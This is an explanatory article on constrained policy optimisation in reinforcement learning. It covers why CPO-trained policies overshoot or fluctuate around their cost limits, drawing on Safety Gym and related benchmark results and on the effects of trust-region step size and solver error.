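# Why policies trained by constrained policy optimisation become unstable in testing, and what steadies them

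## What does constrained policy optimisation do, and what does it promise?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A second signal, the cost, records behaviour that the designer wants to limit, such as time spent in a dangerous area. CPO searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost under a set limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the first general-purpose method of this kind that would keep every policy during training, not only the final one, close to satisfying the limit.

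In practice, the cost of successive policies often swings around the limit or stays above it, and a finished policy can behave erratically from one test run to the next. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes instability near the limit as common among policy-optimisation methods. Understanding where it comes from requires knowing what CPO calculates at each update and which quantity its guarantee covers.

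### A robot with a budget

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. In one of them, a small robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. It has to reach a goal circle, and when it arrives a new goal appears somewhere else. Hazards are marked circles scattered over the floor, which the robot can drive through without physical resistance. Each run of the task, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each one.

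The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. Every step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit, written $d$, to 25, so the robot may spend on average at most 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into behaviour. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

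Instead of limiting the cost, a designer could subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that designers can't work out beforehand which multiple gives the level of safety they want. The robot will be unsafe if the multiple is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A limit also fits the way safety requirements usually work, because once the cost is low enough, reducing it further doesn't make the system usefully safer.

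The formal name for a problem of this shape is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward, and one or more costs with their limits. With a single cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

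where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $J_R$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. The theory behind CPO uses this discounted sum, while the Safety Gym limit of 25 applies to a plain count of steps. The two put quite different numbers on the same behaviour: 25 hazard steps spread evenly over an episode come to about 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.995, the value in the 2017 experiments.

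The best policy under a limit may have to act at random. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) give the intuition that a mixture of actions can exactly meet a limit that a fixed choice would break. Suppose the robot can take a short route with 40 hazard steps or a detour with 10. If the short route earns more reward, the best option under an average limit of 25 is to choose by tossing a coin. Half the episodes then have 40 hazard steps and half have 10, so the average is exactly 25.

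When the problem is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming finds such a policy directly. The robot's problem is far too large for that, so CPO starts from some policy and improves it through many small updates.

### What each update asks for

Before CPO adopts a new policy it needs a forecast of what that policy will cost, and the forecast has to come from data that the old policy gathered. The forecast rests on critics, learned networks that predict future reward or future cost from a given state. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cost advantage of an action as

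$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s).$$

Here $V_C(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ onwards under the policy, and $Q_C(s,a)$ is the expected cost when the next action is $a$. A positive cost advantage, $Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s)$, means that the action brings more cost than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose the robot faces a hazard, and its policy drives straight on a quarter of the time and turns away otherwise. If driving on leads to an expected 8 units of further cost and turning away leads to 4, then $V_C$ is 5 and the cost advantages are +3 and −1. These average to zero under the present policy, as cost advantages always do. Under a new policy that drives on half the time, they average +1, so the new policy has a higher expected cost in this state.

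Averaging these numbers over all the states that the new policy will visit would give the exact change in cost. Those states are unknown until someone runs the new policy, so CPO averages over the states that the old policy visited instead. The result is the surrogate cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that surrogates of this kind match the true quantity in value and gradient at the old policy. The surrogate cost is therefore a good forecast for small policy changes but can become inaccurate for larger ones.

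With $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ updates, the CPO update is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d - J_C(\pi_k) \quad \text{and} \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The subscript $s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi$ means the states come from the old policy, with later ones discounted, and the actions from the candidate. The reward advantage $A_R$, like the cost advantage $A_C$, describes actions relative to the old policy. The update maximises the expected reward advantage over candidates whose forecast change in cost is at most $d - J_C(\pi_k)$, which keeps the surrogate cost, the old policy's cost plus that change, within the limit. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns an average per step into a total per episode. At $\gamma = 0.995$ it equals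 200, so an average cost advantage of 0.01 gives a forecast rise of 2 in discounted cost.

The last condition helps keep the forecast accurate by limiting how much the policy can change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical; $\bar D_{KL}$ is its mean over the states that the old policy visits. The policies that satisfy the condition form the trust region, and its radius $\delta$ is the step size. Achiam and colleagues used a $\delta$ of 0.01, which lets the centre of the curve move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations for a single motor whose commands follow a bell curve of fixed width. Because the condition applies to a mean, the policy can change far more than this in a few states if it hardly changes in the rest.

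Achiam and colleagues had also derived an update that would never break the limit if expectations were computed exactly. That update penalises any divergence from the old policy, and for discount factors near 1 the penalty is so large that the policy might hardly change. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region, which allows larger steps but no longer strictly guarantees that the limit holds. There is only an upper bound on how far one update can overshoot it.

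### The algorithm in order

A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, so solving the problem above directly would take too much computation. The practical algorithm solves an approximation and then checks the answer.

In each round, CPO first collects a batch of episodes under the current policy. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per batch for the small robot, or thirty episodes. CPO then uses the batch and the critics to estimate $g$, the gradient of the reward surrogate with respect to the parameters; $b$, the gradient of the surrogate cost; and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, the excess cost. If the average cost per episode is 31 and the limit $d$ is 25, $c$ is +6.

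Writing $x = \theta - \theta_k$ for the change in parameters, CPO then replaces the update by

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Reward and cost are now linear approximations. The divergence needs a quadratic one because its value and slope are both zero at $x = 0$, so a linear approximation would be zero everywhere. $H$ is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives.

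In this approximate problem the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters and the cost limit is a flat boundary somewhere in the same space. What happens next depends on whether the boundary cuts the ellipsoid. The largest change in cost that any allowed update can be expected to bring is $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}$. Suppose this comes to 4 hazard steps per episode:

| Mean cost of the current policy | Excess $c$ | What the update does |
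|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | Maximises reward alone, since no allowed update could reach the limit |
| 23 | −2 | Maximises reward while the forecast cost rises by at most 2 |
| 27 | +2 | Maximises reward among updates that cut the forecast cost by at least 2 |
| 31 | +6 | Takes a recovery step, since no allowed update cuts the forecast cost by 6 |

Whenever an allowed update can meet the limit, the solution has the form

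$$x = \frac{1}{\kappa} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{g^\top H^{-1} b + \kappa c}{b^\top H^{-1} b}\Big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost, a penalty weight that sets how much reward the update gives up per unit of cost. It is large when the direction that raises reward also raises cost, or when the policy already exceeds its limit. The other number, $\kappa$, is the multiplier on the trust region and sets the step length. (The 2017 paper writes $\nu$ for the cost multiplier and $\lambda$ for the trust-region one, but most work on penalties uses $\lambda$ for cost.) Finding these two numbers is the dual problem, which replaces a search over thousands of parameters with a search over two. For a single cost limit, Achiam and colleagues give the solution in closed form. $H$ is too large to invert, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$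 with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure.

If no allowed update can meet the limit, CPO ignores reward and moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

This is the recovery step. In the example it lowers the forecast from 31 to 27, so the next round can try an ordinary update. The 2017 algorithm takes steps that only reduce cost when a policy is too far over the limit to return in one update, so the robot still pursues reward at a mean cost of 27. *SB-TRPO* (2025) overstates this by describing CPO as taking such steps whenever a policy breaks the limit.

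Either way, the proposed change comes from an approximation and may violate the conditions. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search. It recomputes the surrogates and the divergence for the proposed policy on the same batch and, if the policy fails the conditions, shortens the step and tries again. In OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, the code accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. For a policy already over its limit, it requires only that the surrogate cost not rise. The robot at 27 hazard steps should have shed 2, but the line search would accept an update that shed none. After the policy update, the code refits both critics, and the next round begins with new episodes.

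The treatment of the multiplier separates CPO from its main rivals, the penalty methods, also called Lagrangian or primal–dual methods. These maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and adjust the multiplier as they go along:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Bista calls the result a learned price of violating the limit: it rises while the cost is too high and falls once there is room to spare. Such a price has a memory. With $\alpha = 0.01$, ten updates at a mean cost of 35 add 1 to the multiplier, and when the cost comes back to 25 that 1 is still there, to wear off only while the cost runs below the limit. CPO carries nothing over. It computes $\lambda$ afresh from the current batch, so the same policy with the same data and critics gets the same multiplier whatever happened before. Achiam and colleagues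 considered this a decisive advantage, because a penalty method guarantees the limit only for the policy at which it converges, and makes no promise about the policies on the way there.

### What the promise covers

Constrained policy optimisation's guarantee covers only the expected cost of the new policy. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the update, its expected cost can exceed $d$ only by a bounded amount, and the bound tightens as $\delta$ shrinks. The guarantee applies at every update, which is better than one that applies only at the end of training.

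The bound also describes an idealised algorithm. Tangri and Calliess, who extend it to another kind of limit, note that neither version accounts for error in estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes. *CSPO* (2026) likewise describes the guarantees as holding under idealised assumptions, and finds that practical trust-region methods are sensitive to approximation error. The bound also assumes that the update has a solution, so it does not cover recovery steps. To allow for approximation error, Achiam and colleagues advised building in a safety factor, and in most of their experiments they constrained an inflated cost, which added to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards. Ray and colleagues left out that addition when they tested CPO on Safety Gym.

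The limit applies to expected cost, so even a perfect solution can exceed it in a single episode. The coin-tossing robot meets its limit of 25 exactly, yet half its episodes have a cost of 40. A policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth also averages 25. The central complaint in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) is that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A designer who cares about single episodes needs a different limit, for example on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds $d$, or on the cost at every step.

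The promise also does not cover changed conditions. The expectation in $J_C$ is taken over the layouts and physics of the training environment. Safety Gym randomises its layouts, so a layout the robot has never seen still belongs to the distribution that the limit covers, but a floor with twice as many hazards does not. Safety Gym offers harder versions of its tasks with denser hazards, and Ray and colleagues list moving from the easier version to the harder one as a separate research problem.

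### Three things that "unstable" can mean

Expected cost can change from one update to the next because training produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ and so on, each with its own expected cost. These costs may settle, drift or oscillate, meaning that they keep crossing the limit in both directions. An average over the whole training run can hide oscillation completely, because policies that alternate between costs of 5 and 45 produce the same total as policies that all have a cost of 25. Ray and colleagues recommend the average cost per step as a summary of safety during training, but they acknowledge this weakness and say that the oscillating run is clearly less desirable.

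A frozen policy, which runs with fixed parameters and no longer learns, has a constant expected cost. Its episodes still vary because the layouts differ and the policy draws its actions at random.

A frozen policy can also fail under conditions that were absent from training. The expected cost itself then changes, because the episodes come from a different distribution, for example one with more hazards or a more slippery floor.

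Different causes of a high cost in testing are easy to confuse. Suppose someone freezes the last policy of a training run, drives the robot through ten episodes and finds a mean cost of 40. Training may have stopped while the cost was swinging upward, the policy may really average 25 but have met a few unlucky layouts, or the test floor may have more hazards than the training floor did. The mean alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. A smaller step size might have helped with the upswing, but it would not help with the extra hazards. If the layouts were merely unlucky, the only thing to fix is the test, which needs more episodes.

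## How unstable are CPO-trained policies when they are measured?

Most of the evidence comes from training curves, which plot the mean cost of the episodes that each successive policy ran during training. They can show how cost changes from one update to the next, but not much about a finished policy. Few researchers have frozen a CPO policy and tested it separately.

The curves can also show the mean cost either oscillating around the limit or settling above it, which are different failures. If the limit is 25 and a robot's mean cost alternates between 15 and 35 from one policy to the next, it probably needs smaller policy updates. If the cost stays at 35, the updates may already be small and the cost estimate biased.

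### Close to the limit in 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running round a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it collects. The three simulated robots were a point that moves on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. They trained every combination except the humanoid on Gather, with five seeds for the point and ten for the other robots. Each seed fixes the random choices of one training run.

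The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point on Gather, or roughly one bomb every ten episodes, to 10 for the ant and the humanoid on Circle. For comparison, Achiam and colleagues trained the same robots with a learned penalty, using the same trust-region updates as CPO and the better of two learning rates for the multiplier.

CPO brought the cost to the limit and held it there, almost exactly for the point agent. The learned penalty often corrected too much or too little during training, though it usually met the limit by the end. On Ant-Circle, the penalty held the cost near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then jumped because the multiplier had risen too slowly to restrain the new behaviour. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 for the point agent, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce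 the reward.

These curves overstate CPO's precision. In four of the five experiments, they show an inflated cost, which adds the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the true cost that the limit was meant to control. Keeping the inflated cost at the limit should leave the true cost below it, which is good for safety but doesn't show that CPO can hold the true cost at the limit. Achiam and colleagues did compare the true cost with and without the inflation, and found that CPO nearly met the limit even without it.

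Each curve is also an average over five or ten runs. If the runs oscillate at different times, their peaks and troughs cancel out and the average looks smooth. So the curves show that CPO's cost was close to the limit on average across runs, but individual runs may still have oscillated.

### Well above the limit in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues, again including Achiam, got a very different result in 2019. They ran CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks, which combined three robots, three jobs and two densities of obstacles. The robots were Point (the small robot in the earlier example), a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. The jobs were to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Every task had a limit of 25 and was run with three seeds. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

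Costs and rewards vary a lot between these tasks, so Ray and colleagues scaled them before averaging. Their yardstick was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that they trained on reward alone. For a policy with return $J_R$ (its total reward per episode) and cost $J_C$, the scaled scores are

$$\bar J_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_C = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar\rho_C = \frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

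The normalised violation $\bar M_C$ is a policy's excess cost over the limit divided by PPO's excess. If the limit is 25 and PPO ends training with a cost of 125, a policy with a cost of 84 has a normalised violation of 59/100, or 0.59. The cost rate $\rho_C$ is the average cost per step over all of training, whereas return and violation are measured at the end of training.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
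|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) with a cost limit. The two Lagrangian methods add a learned penalty to TRPO and PPO. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO exceeded it by almost 60% as much as PPO did.

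A method can meet the cost limit on average and still score slightly above zero, because the formula counts any cost below the limit as zero violation. For example, runs that end at costs of 15, 25 and 35 average exactly the limit of 25, but their average violation is positive. Ray and colleagues therefore treat a score within noise of zero as success, but CPO's 0.593 is far outside that range.

The average hides a large difference between robots. CPO's violation was 0.353 on the Point tasks, 0.361 on the Car tasks and 1.065 on the Doggo tasks, so Doggo accounts for about three fifths of the total. On Doggo, CPO broke the limit by slightly more than PPO did and earned only 0.552 of PPO's return. The Lagrangian methods met the limit there, but they did so with robots that had learned almost nothing of the task, with returns of 0.054 and 0.000.

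Violation was also higher on the tasks with fewer obstacles (0.757) than on those with more (0.428), but this does not necessarily mean that CPO coped better with dense obstacles. PPO's own cost rises steeply when obstacles are dense, so the same excess is smaller relative to it.

### Why the two results differ

Ray and colleagues concluded that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the limit on nearly all the tasks. They acknowledged that the success of the Lagrangian methods contradicted the 2017 paper, and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than anything CPO had been run on before. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them by changing one factor at a time.

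The tasks differ in ways that matter for CPO. On Circle, the boundaries of the safe strip are in the same place in every episode. Safety Gym shuffles the layout each time, so the mean cost of a batch depends partly on which layouts came up. The Safety Gym batches also generally contained fewer episodes. Ray and colleagues collected 30 per update for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo. Achiam and colleagues collected about 200 for the ant and more than 3,000 for the point on Gather, although only about 50 for the humanoid.

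Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) repeated the Circle experiments in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* while testing their own method, FOCOPS. They used the 2017 geometry and cost function but raised the limit from 10 to 50, and they trained with ten seeds. CPO's final cost was 50.0 ± 3.5 with the ant and 47.9 ± 1.5 with the humanoid. The settings they list don't include a failure predictor, the network that supplied the inflated part of the cost in 2017, so CPO's good result on Circle seems not to depend on it.

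The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals for the mean of ten runs. An interval of ±3.5 implies that the ant's final cost had a standard deviation of roughly 5.6 between runs, so an average of exactly 50 probably includes several runs that ended above the limit. The two Lagrangian methods finished just as close to 50, so CPO's 2017 advantage over a learned penalty did not reappear, at least at the end of training.

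Small batches alone do not explain the Safety Gym result either. Zhang and colleagues also trained six walking, running or swimming robots under a speed limit, with only 2,048 steps per update, or about two full episodes. CPO's average final cost was below the limit for all six. Episodes without random layouts probably resemble one another more, so two of them may estimate the mean better than thirty Safety Gym episodes do.

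Omitting the failure predictor may have hurt CPO more on Safety Gym than on Circle, but none of these studies measured that. The choice of settings may also have hurt CPO's results. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and warned that the results did not show each algorithm's best performance. The 2017 results also depended on tuning. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of the cost estimator made CPO take unsafe steps with the more complex robots, and they searched for a better value.

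Newer results suggest that settings and code explain part of the gap. *CSPO* reports tests of CPO on Safety Gymnasium, a later collection of tasks that includes navigation problems like those in Safety Gym. The tests used CPO code from the OmniSafe library, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives mean cost over the last 100 epochs, or rounds of training, with PPO-Lagrangian for comparison. Ant, Humanoid and Hopper (a one-legged robot) had to keep to a speed limit, and the other four tasks involved unsafe areas.

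| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 22.0 ± 1.6 |
| PointButton | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 24.1 ± 4.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 2.0 |
| CarButton | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 25.8 ± 2.2 |
| Ant | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 1.7 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 25.5 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 22.6 ± 7.1 |

As of 2026, CPO's cost is much closer to its limit than the 2019 scores suggest. It exceeded the limit by about 8% on PointGoal and 33% on CarButton, the worst case in the table, and stayed well below it with the ant and the humanoid. The comparison across years is loose because the software, settings and some task details all changed together. The newer experiments also leave out Doggo, which produced the worst scores in 2019.

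### Steady violation or oscillation?

CPO's cost rate gives some indication of what went wrong in Safety Gym in 2019. It was about two and a half times as high as those of the Lagrangian methods, which finished near the limit of 25. If CPO's cost had swung above and below 25, the swings would largely have cancelled over the whole training run, and its cost rate would have been close to theirs. Any swings must therefore have been around an average well above 25, so the main failure was steady violation.

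The 2026 navigation results look like a milder version of the same thing. On PointGoal and CarGoal, CPO's five runs agreed closely, and the confidence intervals lie entirely above the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian was nearer to the limit or below it, but its runs varied more. CPO's results would fit a small, consistent error in its cost estimate.

However, runs can agree closely even if each one was unsteady. The table gives interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the values and average the rest. A run that stayed near 27 for most of its last 100 epochs but occasionally jumped to 60 could have the same score as one that stayed at 27 throughout.

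*CSPO* also defines two measures that can distinguish the failures when used together. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the mean cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the mean cost returns to within the limit. A run whose mean cost stays at 35 has a violation frequency of 1 and never recovers, while one that alternates between 15 and 35 has a violation frequency of 0.5 and recovers after one epoch.

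The clearest report of fluctuation is a case study in the OmniSafe library's documentation. OmniSafe's developers trained four algorithms on four tasks for 10 million steps with five seeds, and plotted the distribution of cost over all training episodes. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest rewards, but their violations fluctuated significantly, and PPO-Lagrangian's fluctuated more. Projection-based CPO (PCPO), a variant that takes a reward step and then moves the policy back towards the limit, had lower costs and lower rewards than CPO. P3O, a method with a fixed form of penalty, likewise had lower costs and lower rewards than PPO-Lagrangian.

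It is harder to tell what fluctuated, because the distributions pool every episode from every policy in a run. They would be wide if successive policies swung around the limit, if one unchanging policy met both easy and hard layouts, or if early policies had higher costs than later ones. The developers also removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which excluded the rare episodes of very high cost that a safety engineer would most want to see. The case study shows that many individual episodes went over the limit during training, but it can't show how much of this came from CPO's updates, and it doesn't cover frozen policies.

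### Frozen policies on unseen seeds

Zhang and colleagues tested frozen policies on the six robots with speed limits. For each algorithm and robot, they ran the policy from a single training run for ten episodes on ten seeds not used in training. A new seed changes the robot's starting configuration but not its body, the physics or the speed limit. The test therefore measures how a fixed policy's behaviour varies between episodes, not how well it works under changed conditions.

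An appendix to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* gives the costs. The table compares CPO's test results with its average cost at the end of training. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged robots that move in a vertical plane, and Swimmer is a jointed chain.

| Robot | Limit | End of training, mean of ten runs | Test, one frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 100.25 | 80.72 ± 3.82 |
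| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 150.05 | 164.67 ± 9.43 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 80.39 | 52.34 ± 1.95 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 15.83 | 20.30 ± 1.81 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 23.88 | 22.61 ± 0.33 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 78.12 | 40.67 ± 6.86 |

At the end of training, CPO's average cost was at most about 5% below the limit for every robot except the humanoid. In testing, the frozen policies were much less predictable. The HalfCheetah policy's cost was 8% over the limit, and the whole confidence interval was above the limit. The Walker2d policy had half the permitted cost, and the Hopper policy had less than two thirds. The Humanoid policy's cost was almost exactly at the limit, and ten episodes are too few to tell whether it was above or below.

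Part of this difference comes from comparing one run with an average of ten. For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues chose the run with the highest reward among those that met the limit at the end of training. Its cost may be quite different from those of the other nine runs. It may also have met the limit partly by luck, in which case its cost would tend to rise in a fresh test.

The humanoid's reward was much lower in testing than in training, and selection does not explain the gap. The ten CPO runs averaged a reward of about 3,953 at the end of training. The chosen run, supposedly the best of those that met the limit, earned only about 1,815 in testing. This is the strongest sign in these studies that a frozen CPO policy can behave quite differently from its training record, but it concerns a single policy and the cause is unknown.

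The confidence intervals also give a rough idea of how much cost varied between episodes, which differed widely across robots even though the policies were trained with the same algorithm. If each interval comes from ten independent episodes, the standard deviation was about 15 for the HalfCheetah policy, about 11 for Walker2d and about 0.5 for Swimmer.

CPO did no worse than the other methods in this test. Its mean cost exceeded the limit on two robots, HalfCheetah and (barely) Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on two robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS each exceeded it on three. TRPO-Lagrangian had the largest relative breach, with a cost of 32.81 on Swimmer against a limit of 24.52.

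## How does the step size carry a policy over its cost limit?

CPO's cost forecasts get worse as the new policy moves away from the old one, and the step size $\delta$ limits how far it can move. Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far one update can exceed the cost limit at a given $\delta$. The bound holds at any setting, but at the usual ones it is too loose to be useful in practice.

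### How loose the guarantee is

If the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ solves CPO's update exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_s \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. In the earlier hazard example, driving on had a cost advantage of +3 and turning away had one of −1. A new policy that drove on 27.5% of the time instead of 25% would have an average cost advantage of +0.1 in that state.

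The proof bounds the gap between the surrogate cost and the true cost, which arises only because the surrogate uses the old policy's states. The gap is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the two policies' distributions of states. Achiam and colleagues showed that this difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average change in the action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality caps that average at $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region. Multiplying the three terms gives the bound. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because costs add up over an episode and because each changed action also changes the states that follow.

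With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numerator is about 0.014 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the bound allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 140. The limit is about 2.5 in the same discounted units if the robot spreads its 25 hazard steps evenly over 1,000 steps. A robot that spent every step in a hazard would have a discounted cost of 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors, with $\varepsilon$ still at 0.1.

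| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Limit of 25 steps, discounted | Excess that the bound allows | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 563 | 200 |

The last row matches the 2017 experiments, and later work uses similar settings. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) used a $\delta$ of 0.01 and a cost discount of 0.99 for its baseline algorithms. *RECREG* (2026), a study of methods that override unsafe actions, used a $\delta$ of 0.01 and cost discounts of up to 0.99 for CPO.

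A smaller $\delta$ tightens the bound, but only slowly if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. Cutting the allowed excess to 0.25, a tenth of the limit, would require a $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. In practice $\varepsilon$ should shrink too, because it is zero when the new policy equals the old one. If the policy change shrank by the same proportion in every state, a $\delta$ of 0.0001 would make both $\sqrt{2\delta}$ and $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller, and the excess would fall from 140 to 1.4. The trust region can't ensure this because it limits only the mean divergence across states, so a large change in one state could keep $\varepsilon$ large.

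Other methods face the same trade-off. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which limits the cost in individual states, also replaces its theoretical penalty with a trust region because strictly following the theory often gives very small steps.

### An error that grows with the square of the step

The bound covers the worst case. To see how the error behaves in an ordinary update, it helps to expand the true cost around the current parameters:

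$$J_C(\theta_k + x) = J_C(\theta_k) + b^\top x + \tfrac12\, x^\top M x + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the change in parameters, $b$ is the cost gradient and $M$ is the matrix of the true cost's second derivatives. CPO's linear forecast includes only the first two terms. Doubling the step doubles the forecast change in cost but roughly quadruples the error.

The surrogate cost is nonlinear and includes some second-order effects, but it misses those that come from visiting different states. Suppose an update makes the robot pass closer to hazards and also makes it turn away later when it is close. The old policy was rarely close, so turning later hardly affects the surrogate. Under the new policy the robot is close much more often, so the two changes together raise the cost by more than the sum of their separate effects.

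The length of a step is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, and the error grows roughly with the square of that length, so it is roughly proportional to $\delta$. Suppose that at $\delta = 0.01$ one update can lower the forecast cost by up to 6 units, and that the error can reach 9. At $\delta = 0.0001$ the step is a tenth as long, so the largest forecast cut is 0.6 and the error is at most about 0.09. The maximum error has fallen from 150% of the largest forecast cut to about 15%.

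To guarantee that a step of a given length lowers the cost, we need to know how sharply the cost can curve. Suppose the cost gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and a step along direction $v$ initially lowers the cost at rate $r$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the cost by at most $-\eta r + \tfrac12 L\eta^2\|v\|^2$, so the cost falls if $\eta < 2r/(L\|v\|^2)$. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of argument to find a single step size that both raises the task return and lowers a measure of risk, even when the two gradients conflict. For a neural-network policy, $L$ is usually unknown, so engineers tend to choose $\delta$ by trial and error.

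CPO also keeps taking long steps as it approaches a good policy. Its approximate problem has a linear objective, so the best solution generally lies on the edge of the trust region. Even a tiny reward gradient therefore produces a full-length step unless the line search shortens it. As the true gradient shrinks, noise makes up more of its estimate, so late updates can be as long as early ones but point in a less accurate direction.

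### What the solver adds and the line search catches

CPO's solver also introduces error, because it runs the conjugate gradient method for a fixed number of iterations to approximate $H^{-1}b$, the direction that lowers cost fastest for a given divergence. The method needs more iterations when $H$ is ill-conditioned, meaning that the policy's behaviour is far more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others.

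In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) traced a failure to this cause. They trained PCPO, their variant of CPO, to control traffic lights, with a limit on how long a light could stay red. When they used ten iterations to calculate the cost direction, one version of PCPO broke the limit more than TRPO, which ignores the limit. Using 20 iterations made the direction more accurate and reduced the violations. CPO depends on the same calculation and could fail in the same way, but this experiment covered only PCPO.

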